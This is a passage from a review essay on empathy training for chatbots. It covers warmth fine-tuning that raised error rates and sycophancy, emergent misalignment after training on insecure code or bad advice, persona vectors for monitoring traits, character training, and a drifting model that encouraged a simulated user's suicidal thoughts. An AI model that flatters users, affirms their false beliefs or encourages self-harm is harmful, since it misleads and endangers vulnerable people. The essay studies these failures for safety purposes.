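Even a chatbot with the right norms can be tiresome if it copies training replies that keep arguing after the speaker has agreed. In another ProsocialDialog sample, a speaker plans to set off a fire alarm as a prank but gives up after one objection, saying, "You are right, what the hell am I thinking." The worker's next message still explains that the prank is a crime, disrupts people's lives, wastes the fire department's resources and could get the speaker into serious trouble. Kim and colleagues had asked workers to be encouraging once a speaker backed down, so this reply departs from their instructions.

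In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, such as the harm the request would do, and only 6% cited the model's own rules. Expressions of empathy were rare. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%. Even when the request concerned suicide or self-harm, about 40% of refusals condemned it as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude.

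Li and colleagues studied requests for help with something harmful, which differ somewhat from users' accounts of what they have done, and did not ask users how the refusals felt. Some participants in *Polite But Boring?* (2026) disliked a chatbot that challenged their choices. One found it "strange they were questioning my decision not to vote", and others called its tone "snarky" or "rude". But in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 9.5% of the user discussions raised serious concerns about ChatGPT's sycophancy, including its failure to push back when users behaved badly.

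The evidence on how best to push back is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which appeals to empathy reduced offensive speech the most. Xu and colleagues review earlier studies of users who insult a chatbot. In one, people preferred an apologetic, emotional reply to evasion or a counter-attack. In another, addressing the user by name and avoiding the subject reduced further abuse more than confrontation, empathy or asking why they had said it. The reply people like best may therefore not be the one that changes their behaviour, and users who insult a chatbot may need a different response from those who confess harmful conduct to it.

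### Later uses and current models

Developers and researchers still use ProsocialDialog. *LLM360 K2* (2025) lists all 58,137 dialogues among the safety training data for a large open model. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) describes a research competition that gave entrants the dataset to develop their systems. *Lattice* (2026) uses it to test guardrails, which are filters that determine when a chatbot needs to step in. It keeps only conversations that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless. This makes scoring easier, but it discards the disagreements that Kim and colleagues deliberately preserved, including cases like the speaker whose family threw them out.

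Some newer work uses preferences between replies instead of single demonstrations. *ProSocialAlign* (2025) introduces a dataset of 23,500 prompts, each with two safe replies and a label for which one better shows a given prosocial quality. Because both replies are safe, the comparison can teach a model how to decline or object well, not only that it should.

Current models still often fail to object. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models in 2025 and found that, among replies that took a clear side on a user's problematic action, an average of 47% endorsed it. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that models become more sycophantic when a user's message includes emotional context. One of its tests is whether the reply suggests, even partly or indirectly, that the user has done or is about to do something wrong. The effect of emotional context is a serious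 weakness because people who describe their misconduct to a chatbot are often upset about it.

How firmly a chatbot should object also depends on the type of wrongdoing. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) sorts users' behaviour into six categories, including serious crimes, moral dilemmas, rude remarks and bad habits such as procrastination. A firm objection suits a planned fraud but would be excessive for someone who has put off a chore.

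Researchers have also defined more precisely what a chatbot should not endorse. The instructions for an AI judge in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) separate a user's feelings and character from their actions. Advice counts as approval of an action if it treats the action as reasonable and builds on it, even without praising it, but saying "Your feelings are valid" does not. By this standard, a chatbot could tell the man who plans to humiliate his former wife at the wedding that his anger makes sense, but it could not help him with the speech.

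## Experiments on what empathy training changes elsewhere

The experiments so far mostly measured the trait researchers had trained. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained models to be warm and then checked whether their answers were true. Warmth here means a friendly, caring and validating style of reply, measured separately from correctness.

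### Warmer replies with the same facts

The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes how researchers built training data from 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, containing 3,667 replies. They drew equally on six kinds of request, including factual questions, computer code and requests that ChatGPT had refused, so that the models would not learn warmth for only one kind of task. GPT-4o then rewrote each reply in the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend". Its instructions, which the preprint includes, were to show empathy, validate the user's feelings and say "we", but to preserve every fact. The researchers checked 50 of the rewrites by hand.

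They fine-tuned five models on the resulting data: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They measured warmth by using GPT-2, a small older model, to calculate how much more probable a reply is after words like "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes.

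Suppose a user asks how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth, and the original reply is "About 8 minutes and 20 seconds." A rewrite that followed the instructions might be "What a lovely thing to wonder about! It takes about 8 minutes and 20 seconds for the Sun's light to reach us." The rewrite keeps the fact, but fine-tuning on it with the ordinary next-word loss makes the friendly opening more probable along with the number.

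After this training, Mistral-Small was asked whether Hitler died in Berlin in 1945 or escaped to Argentina. It began, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together," then wrote that many people believe he escaped and that declassified American documents support the idea. This could happen even if the training replies contained no falsehoods about Hitler. A chatbot continues from the words it has already produced, and that opening leads more naturally into a good story than into a plain statement that he died in Berlin.

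### How much accuracy the models lost

Ibrahim and colleagues used 500 questions from each of three existing tests: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as queries about a relative). They also used Disinfo, which has 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other false claims. GPT-4o marked the answers, and its marks matched those of two human markers on 90% and 86% of a sample.

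Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the average increase was 7.43 points. This was a large relative increase, 60.3% on average, because the original error rates were only 4% to 35%.

The range of 10 to 30 percentage points in the paper's abstract describes the larger effects rather than the typical one. In the preprint's tables, which average over the four tests, GPT-4o lost at most 8.2 points under any condition. The largest loss was Qwen-32b's when the user was sad and stated a false belief. Its accuracy in that condition fell from 76.8% to 49.3%, a loss of 27.5 percentage points. It gave 36% fewer correct answers and more than twice as many wrong ones. In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth training makes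 chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", which seems to report percentage points as per cent.

### Sadness and false beliefs

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately." Emotional remarks overall widened the gap between warm and original models from 7.43 to 8.87 points, and sad ones widened it to 11.9. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. The narrowing fits poorly with the idea that warm models simply try to please, since an admirer would seem easy to please.

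The average for sadness also combines opposite effects in different models. According to the preprint's tables, a sad remark widened the gap for both Llama models and Qwen-32b but narrowed it for Mistral-Small (from 15.1 points to 9.2) and GPT-4o (from 4.1 to 2.3).

To test for sycophancy, the researchers had the user propose a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Warm models then made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals, which means they were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief. The gap was 12.1 points when the user also added an emotional remark, and 6.8 when the question included neither the remark nor the wrong answer. More than half of the gap therefore seems to be ordinary inaccuracy, which appears even when the user expresses no opinion, and the rest extra agreement.

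### Why warmth might cost accuracy

One explanation is that warmth and agreement go together in human writing. People soften hard truths for their friends and tell them white lies, so a model that learns to write like a friend may pick up both habits. Another is that GPT-4o added the agreement when it rewrote the replies. It was instructed to offer reassurance and validation, and a check of 50 of the 3,667 replies could easily miss an occasional softened correction. Or the cause may be unrelated to warmth, because further training of any kind can damage what a model learned earlier.

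To test whether fine-tuning itself damages a model, Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be terse and neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below, depending on the condition. This is good evidence against general damage in those three models. Warm models also scored about as well as the originals on school-level mathematics and a broad multiple-choice exam, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the exam. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average loss in accuracy from 7.43 points to 6.99.

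GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing reassurance and validation from the warm ones. Any garbled facts in the warm replies would have carried over, and the cold models did well, so garbled facts are an unlikely cause. But the cold control can't separate the other two explanations, because GPT-4o could also have removed any agreement that had slipped into the warm replies.

Models that had no warmth training provide better evidence that warmth and agreement are already linked. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed models to be warm and the user stated a false belief, errors rose by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. Rewritten replies can't explain this rise, though the instructions still asked for validation. The effect was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning, and Llama-70b became about 4 points more accurate on plain questions. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*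 (2026) reports that models playing more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in nine of 13 cases. One of the other four showed a moderate tendency in the opposite direction.

Llama-70b declined 633 of 14,000 medical prompts before warmth training and only 50 afterwards, while its cold version declined 710. Llama-8b changed in much the same way. The medical scores exclude refusals, so some of the warm models' extra errors may come from questions that the original models declined. This could account for a few percentage points on one test in two models, but not for the general result.

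### A control with the replies left alone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the comparison should have included a model trained on the same conversations without rewriting. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models on the original replies or on warm rewrites. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

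| Model | Test | Before training | Unchanged replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedQA | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| Qwen3-8B | MedQA | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | TriviaQA | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | TruthfulQA | 73 | 70 | 71 |
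| DeepSeek-R1 | MedQA | 68 | 58 | 59 |

Training on warm replies and training on unchanged ones both lowered every score. Warm replies lowered scores more in four comparisons, less in four, and by the same amount in one. Shi and colleagues attribute the drops mainly to the mismatch between long, rambling chats and short factual tests.

This is a serious challenge for small models, but it doesn't overturn the cold control's result. Ibrahim and colleagues ran that control only on larger models and with about a tenth as many conversations. Their smallest model, Llama-8b, had no cold version and was the one whose general knowledge suffered. General damage may well explain much of the loss in models of that size, and warmth may well explain more of it in larger ones. Unlike Ibrahim and colleagues, Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA.

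A second experiment from Shi and colleagues suggests that warmth is partly to blame after all. They had GPT-4o write two sets of replies to 4,803 prompts that resembled the tests. The first set was uniformly warm, while the second matched its tone to the task: direct for mathematics, firm for users with mistaken opinions, professional for medicine, and warm for emotional support. They trained models on each set, then gave them an honesty test that puts a model under pressure to contradict what it has said it believes. Llama scored 27% after training on the warm replies and 42% after training on the mixed tones. Qwen scored 22% and 51%, and DeepSeek 55% and 62%. All three models were less honest after training on constant warmth, although the firm replies also gave the models trained on mixed tones direct practice in disagreeing.

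On a separate test of sycophancy, the untrained models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 93% of the time, so the researchers could hardly have detected any harm. Their findings on emotion also differ from those of Ibrahim and colleagues. Emotional remarks made all six versions tested more honest, and desperate remarks had the largest effect on the Llama versions. Medical reasoning got worse in five of the six. Llama without the extra training sometimes answered an upset person's medical question by referring them to a crisis service.

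### Attempts to keep both

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might give. Cheung and Yang (2026) tried something similar in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They had GPT-4o rewrite users' messages to be blunt, sceptical and hard to please, and the replies to be warm and calming. The training conversations then include kindness towards difficult people, so warmth no longer always comes with agreement.

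They measured how often each model complied with 300 harmful instructions. They also tested training on EmpatheticDialogues, which raised compliance from 40% to 75% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 60% to 88% for Mistral-7B and from 37% to 59% for SmolLM3-3B. Compliance fell slightly for Llama-3.1-8B, from 94% to 90%, but it had little room to rise. ESConv, a dataset written by crowdworkers with some training in emotional support, did less harm and lowered compliance in two of the four models.

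Ibrahim and colleagues had found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. The difference may be due to their training data, which included polite refusals, while the listeners in EmpatheticDialogues had almost nothing to refuse. Cheung and Yang did not train a control model on equally short but unsympathetic chats. As they acknowledge, earlier research found that ordinary training data can also weaken refusals, so empathy may not be the cause.

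Training on Cheung and Yang's own conversations made all four models warmer and less compliant than before. Rewriting only the users' messages brought most of the safety but none of the warmth, so the calm replies were necessary for the warmth. The refusals themselves are less convincing. When a user asked for the best way to torture someone, the improved model apologised, said it wasn't sure what the user meant, and offered to help if they explained. This reads more like a misunderstanding than the warm refusal Cheung and Yang call it.

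Current commercial models show the same tension. *FIGS* (2026) tests eight of them on conversations that invite sycophancy and on others where the user deserves some validation. Under an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the first kind of conversation, and seven of the eight were too cold in at most 5.5% of the second. Telling them to put accuracy first made all eight colder. Cold replies rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

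### Narrow training and general conduct

Like warmth training, other kinds of narrow training can have wide effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned on insecure code also began to give harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored" (recounted in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026). This effect is called emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behavior that conflicts with what the developers intended.

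Training a model on bad advice has the same effect as training it on bad code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, reports this effect in GPT-4o after training on wrong advice in several fields, including car maintenance. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not produce it, so the content of the replies mattered as well as the training process. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a small model, OLMo 3 7B, gave misaligned answers less than 5% of the time before such training and more than 40% afterwards. The misalignment was worst on questions about safety, but it also spread to everyday advice about relationships.

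One explanation is that a model learns from its general training text how many kinds of people write. When it is then trained on thousands of careless answers, the easiest way to reproduce them may be to write on every subject like the careless or malicious person who would give them. A rival explanation is forgetting, in which the new training overwrites earlier training in safe behaviour. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer site. The most down-voted answers caused more misalignment than the most up-voted ones, but the up-voted ones caused some too, which fits forgetting rather well.

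Ibrahim and colleagues see their result as part of this pattern. If examples teach a model what kind of speaker to be, thousands of supportive replies may teach it to act like a friend who avoids unwelcome facts. The comparison is limited, because the warm replies were not harmful in themselves and the warm models still refused harmful requests.

Training on harmless data can limit emergent misalignment. In the OpenAI study, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on equal parts bad advice and ordinary chat. Only one became significantly misaligned, in 18% of its answers. Developers of empathetic chatbots could also try mixing ordinary chat into their training data.

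### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed a way to detect such shifts inside a model. They represent a trait as a persona vector, a direction in the model's internal numbers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It works as follows for sycophancy:

1. A language model turns the description into instructions to be sycophantic, instructions not to be, and a set of questions.
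2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the researchers record its internal numbers at a chosen layer.
3. They average the numbers for each group of replies and subtract: v = h̄₊ − h̄₋. Here h̄₊ is the average for sycophantic replies, h̄₋ is the average for the others, and v is the persona vector.

This example uses two numbers per layer, though real models have thousands. If sycophantic replies average (5, 2) and the others average (1, 2), then v = (4, 0), so only the first number changes with the trait. Dividing v by its length gives the direction d = (1, 0). A model's score for the trait is h̄ · d, where h̄ is its average over some test prompts and the dot is the same sum of products that retrieval chatbots use. If h̄ moves from (2, 1) to (3, 1) during fine-tuning, the score rises from 2 to 3, a warning that the model is drifting towards sycophancy.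 *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applies this check throughout training, using 115 neutral prompts.

Chen and colleagues also used the score before training to predict how a trait would shift. They compared the training replies with the model's own replies to the same prompts, because training replies that score higher for a trait than the model's own are likely to push the model towards it. A developer could screen warm rewrites for sycophancy this way and drop the highest-scoring ones.

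Developers can adjust a trait while the model writes by replacing its internal activations, h, with h + αv, where v is the vector for that trait. A negative α suppresses the trait and a positive one strengthens it. Chen and colleagues also tried adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. If the vector already supplies the sycophancy in the training replies, fine-tuning does less to make the model itself sycophantic.

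*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering a large Llama model towards honesty only partly reversed the misalignment caused by earlier training. Training on risky financial advice had raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Two forms of steering, using a vector taken from the model before that training, raised honesty to 79.4% and 74.6%, but 24.2% and 20.8% of answers were still misaligned.

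Persona vectors may also help explain where the traits come from. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken very early in a model's general training can still steer the finished chatbot. This fits the idea that fine-tuning draws on characters the model already learned from human writing.

A persona vector contains every average difference between the two groups of replies, including unintended ones, which is a particular problem for warmth. If the warm examples also agree with the user more often, the "warmth" vector will include agreement, and strengthening warmth will also strengthen agreement. Cheung and Yang measured the angle between a direction for warmth and one for complying with harmful requests. Training on kind replies to disagreeable users appeared to make the two directions less alike, although they describe the evidence as only suggestive.

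## Experiments that train several traits or a whole character

The models in the previous section used the same warm manner for everything, including medical questions. An alternative is to train empathy alongside other qualities, so that a chatbot also learns when to be empathetic. Smith and colleagues tried this in 2020 with BlendedSkillTalk, a dataset of conversations in which crowdworkers moved between showing sympathy, sharing knowledge and talking about themselves.

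### Blending empathy with other skills

Smith and colleagues used a retrieval model, which picks its replies from its training data. They fine-tuned separate copies of it on three older datasets: EmpatheticDialogues, Wizard of Wikipedia (informed discussions of a topic) and ConvAI2 (small talk between people with short invented biographies, called personas). They trained other copies on several datasets. Crowdworkers then held at least 100 conversations with each version and rated it from 1 to 5. Unlike most of the raters described earlier, these crowdworkers judged whether the chatbot had understood their own feelings.

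| Version | Empathy | Knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia only | 2.9 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| ConvAI2 only | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| EmpatheticDialogues only | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| BlendedSkillTalk only | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| All three older datasets | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| All three, then BlendedSkillTalk | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Three separate models, picked at random | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Three separate models, picked by a classifier | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

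Each rating has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.2 or ±0.3. The model trained on empathy alone scored 3.3 for empathy, too close to the small-talk model's 3.1 to show any advantage. The model that learned all three skills and then practised blending them scored 3.8 for empathy and 3.6 overall. Some of its lead may come from having more training data.

The versions in the last two rows used the same three specialised models and differed only in how they chose which model would reply on each turn, so more data can't explain the difference in their scores. Choosing at random gave 2.9 for empathy, while a classifier that read the conversation first gave 3.6. Much of what people experienced as empathy therefore depended on timing. Smith and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can talk about itself at almost any point, but that it has to show knowledge and sympathy at the right time.

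A model can also learn the wrong cue for when to use a skill. Of the three older datasets, only ConvAI2 gave speakers personas, so a model trained on all three could learn to make small talk whenever it has a persona. Smith and colleagues tested the model on BlendedSkillTalk, which gives every speaker a persona, and 64.4% of the replies it picked came from ConvAI2, 24.2% from EmpatheticDialogues and 11.3% from Wizard of Wikipedia. If a user had just lost his wife, the chatbot might respond with small talk about its persona.

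The researchers fixed this by adding a persona and a topic to every training conversation that lacked them, so their presence no longer indicated which skill to use. ConvAI2's share fell to 38.9%, and the others rose to 31.6% and 29.4%. Training on BlendedSkillTalk without this correction had hardly helped, leaving ConvAI2's share at 61.1%. All the ratings in the table come from corrected versions, so we don't know how much the bias would have annoyed users.

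### BlenderBot

Roller and colleagues fine-tuned BlenderBot on the same four datasets, but most versions wrote their own replies. Judges compared its conversations with those of Meena, a Google chatbot, and said which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation. They chose the best version of BlenderBot over Meena 75% of the time, and a version trained only on Reddit 53% of the time.

BlenderBot's win over Meena depended as much on the length of its replies as on its training in conversational skills. The winning version had to write at least 20 tokens per reply. Without that rule, the same fine-tuned model won only 50% of comparisons with Meena. The judges answered questions about how engaging and how human the speakers seemed, not how empathetic they were, so the win is weak evidence about BlenderBot's empathy.

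The fine-tuning made a small version of BlenderBot less offensive. A safety classifier flagged 17.8% of its replies to Reddit conversations before fine-tuning and 9.5% afterwards. In friendly small talk, the figure fell from 12.1% to 1.6%.

Judges found BlenderBot almost as engaging as people talking to each other, preferring it in 49% of comparisons. Roller and colleagues thought this result flattered it, and described several failures:

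- **Copying the user.** If a user mentioned having a dog, BlenderBot tended to claim one too, and to love walking it. It also liked the user's favourite bands.
- **Forgetting and contradiction.** It sometimes asked what pets a user had after the user had already mentioned a dog.
- **Invented facts.** It made factual errors easily when people pressed it, and often changed the subject instead of going deeper.
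- **Stock phrases.** It used "do you have" 110 times in 100 conversations, compared with 6 times in a similar amount of human talk.

The copying is an early, mostly harmless relative of sycophancy.

The test conversations lasted only about 14 turns, which Roller and colleagues thought too short to expose these faults. They doubled the length and found no significant decline in the second half, but suspected that the conversations needed to be even longer. BlenderBot could also process only the last 128 tokens of a conversation, so if a user described a bereavement at the start, the chatbot would soon no longer have access to that message.

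BlenderBot 2.0 added a long-term memory and internet search, which reduced invented facts from 9.1% to 3.0%. Lee, Shim and colleagues (2022) found in *There is no rose without a thorn* that the chatbot still gave repetitive and irrelevant replies, and in one case insulted people of a particular nationality.

### A written description instead of a dataset

Smith and colleagues expected their approach to work for other qualities, such as humour, as long as each had its own dataset. Collecting a dataset for every trait is slow, and the datasets may still not show how the traits fit together. Character training instead starts from a written description of the whole character.

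Commercial developers already work this way. Anthropic's method builds on Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own replies against written principles, and aims to instil traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec, a public document that lists the behaviour it wants. Neither company had disclosed its full method when Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published *Open Character Training* (2025), which describes what they believed was the first open version.

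They wrote descriptions of 11 personas (here meaning characters for the chatbot itself), including sarcastic, poetic, sycophantic and deliberately misaligned ones. Two of the 11 are versions of kindness. The "loving" persona validates feelings and offers gentle, hopeful support, while the "flourishing" persona tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first. The researchers trained three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, to adopt each persona:

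1. **Description.** The researchers wrote about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously".
2. **Contrast.** A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, read the description and answered a set of prompts in character. The small model answered the same prompts without seeing the description. Training then pushed the small model towards the larger model's replies and away from its own.
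3. **Reflection.** The small model wrote 10,000 pieces about itself, such as letters, diary entries and encyclopedia-style biographies. It also held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, each ten turns long.
4. **Further imitation.** The researchers fine-tuned the small model on these 12,000 texts.

The second step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate model to score replies. The standard formula is:

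L = −log σ(β[(log p(y⁺) − log p₀(y⁺)) − (log p(y⁻) − log p₀(y⁻))])

The larger model's reply is y⁺ and the small model's own reply is y⁻. The model in training assigns probability p to a reply, and it assigned p₀ before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, controls how strongly the model responds to the contrast between the two replies.

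Before training, p and p₀ are equal, so the expression in square brackets is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training raises log p(y⁺) by 5 and lowers log p(y⁻) by 5, the expression becomes 10 and the loss falls to about 0.31. The model learns from the difference between a reply in character and its usual reply, much as GeDi learned from the difference between toxic and non-toxic text.

Character training still uses demonstrations, but a model now writes them on request. Maiya and colleagues added a small amount of the ordinary imitation loss on the larger model's replies, and the fourth step consists entirely of imitation. No judge checks which of the two replies is better, because the method always treats the in-character reply as preferable. If GLM 4.5 Air plays the loving persona by flattering someone who needs correcting, the small model learns to flatter too.

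The reflections are meant to fill in details that the description leaves out. For example, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Nobody checked whether the details that the loving model generated about itself suited a kind chatbot.

### Stated traits and shown traits

Asking a chatbot to describe its own character is a poor test of training. Maiya and colleagues cite research in which chatbots' descriptions of themselves only weakly matched people's impressions of them. They also cite work in which assigning a personality through a prompt changed what chatbots said about themselves much more than what they did.

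They therefore looked for revealed preferences, meaning preferences shown by choices. They gave a model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered a message that a real user had sent to a chatbot, and an AI judge decided which trait the answer showed. After 25,000 such answers, the researchers gave each of about 150 traits an Elo score, a rating based on wins and losses, as in chess.

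Training on the loving persona brought the three models much closer to the same character. The average correlation between their preference rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87, where 1 means an identical order. Training also suppressed traits that the descriptions never mentioned. For example, both kind personas made Llama less inclined to arrogance. The flourishing version became more concerned with ethics and less sycophantic, and the loving version became gentler and more contemplative.

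This separation of care from agreement is encouraging, because a dataset of sympathetic replies can easily mix the two. But GLM 4.5 Air both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so its judgements may only reflect how closely the replies resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk of circularity and say that human raters would strengthen the findings. Picking "supportive" over "pedantic" when given the choice also doesn't show that a model can reply well to a user who wants praise for being unsupportive of others.

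### Training compared with prompts and steering

Character training costs a developer more than writing a system prompt (instructions the model reads before every conversation) or steering the model with something like a persona vector. Maiya and colleagues compared these methods with character training on 500 prompts. GLM 4.5 Air judged which of two replies was more coherent while still in character, and the researchers discarded any judgment that changed when they swapped the order of the replies. The table shows how often the character-trained model won, averaged over the 11 personas, with standard errors.

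| Character training compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2% ± 4.2 | 93.4% ± 4.4 | 56.5% ± 6.2 |
| Steering | 78.4% ± 5.2 | 94.4% ± 2.4 | 82.1% ± 6.8 |
| Training without the reflections | 77.0% ± 4.1 | 75.4% ± 3.4 | 87.9% ± 3.1 |

Gemma's result against a system prompt could be chance, but the other results are clear. Maiya and colleagues say Gemma was already good at playing a part without exaggerating it. Steering sometimes produced absurd text, such as a sarcastic answer about vaccines that turned into a long string of hyphenated capitals.

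The researchers also tried to make the models drop their characters, using eight instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A classifier then predicted the persona behind each reply. On average, it did best with the character-trained models. System prompts often failed to maintain the character, while steering maintained it well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen.

In a related test, the untrained model wrote the first reply in a conversation and the trained model continued after the user wrote "Tell me more." The classifier's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma, compared with 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84 without the reflections. Writing about itself therefore seems to have strengthened each model's character.

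Firmness is not always desirable in a chatbot. The test counts a model as successful if it ignores the instruction "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style", one of the eight used, but a user could reasonably ask for this. Someone who wants a plain list of funeral directors, for example, may not want a tender tone.

Maiya and colleagues report that character training did no notable harm to the models' general abilities, except with the misaligned persona. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with the flourishing one, with standard errors of little more than a point. Gemma's score rose slightly with both, and Qwen improved by more than ten points on a different test. Qwen's drop resembles the losses that Ibrahim and colleagues found after warmth training, but validating users can't be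 the only cause, because the flourishing persona tells hard truths and its score fell almost as much. None of these tests includes a user who insists on a false belief, the situation in which warm models did worst.

### New subjects and later training

Training a character is more useful than training a set of habits if the character carries over to situations the training didn't cover. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that character training can make models avoid risk in such situations, and that the amount of training text mattered far more than any other factor tested. Caution about risk is easier to define than kindness, so this is only indirect evidence that the method would work for empathetic chatbots.

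Bad traits can also spread from one subject to others. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to show a trait in one subject and then tested on others, including health, careers and car maintenance. Models trained to be sycophantic were also sycophantic on the new subjects, and models trained to invent facts also invented them there. An "evil" character carried over more weakly. A developer who accidentally trains a grief-support chatbot to flatter users should therefore expect it to flatter them when it gives advice on unrelated subjects, such as car repair.

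A trained character may also have to survive later training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that character training makes a model slower to learn bad conduct that later training rewards, but does not prevent it. In some of the earlier experiments they review, good behaviour largely survived further training, but in another, a small share of conflicting examples erased it. Companies usually train a chatbot for many purposes, so they need to test its character after all training is finished as well as straight after character training.

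### Drift in long conversations

A model's character can shift during a conversation even if its weights stay the same. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. Maiya and colleagues saw something similar when they had each of their models talk to itself. They stopped at ten turns partly because longer conversations were more likely to become too esoteric to understand.

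Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift inside three larger models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer in up to 275 roles and also as its usual helpful assistant. They calculated the Assistant Axis from the difference, and it is in effect a persona vector for being an ordinary AI assistant. Consultants and reviewers lie towards the assistant end of the axis, and bards and ghosts lie towards the other end.

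Other language models then played users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models under test stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but drifted much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user. In one example of the kind of message that caused drift, the user described a pottery class where their hands had shaken badly.

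This is a problem for empathetic chatbots, because they are meant for vulnerable users. But the drift seems to be less cumulative than the word "drift" implies. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The models were mostly responding to the latest message, whereas in the theory of imitation, errors compound. Long conversations still matter, because earlier replies influence what the user writes next.

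Moving away from the assistant's end isn't necessarily harmful. A distressed person may not want a reply that sounds like a consultant's. In Qwen, a separate direction seemed to run from caregivers and counsellors to hackers and spies, so a model can probably become less like an assistant without becoming less caring. When Lu and colleagues had a model play a role and then asked it a harmful question, its distance from the assistant's end correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers. But "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from that end, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

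The worst cases are serious all the same. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted steadily and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues were able to limit this with activation capping, which stops a model from moving too far along the axis. At each chosen layer, it changes the internal numbers h as follows:

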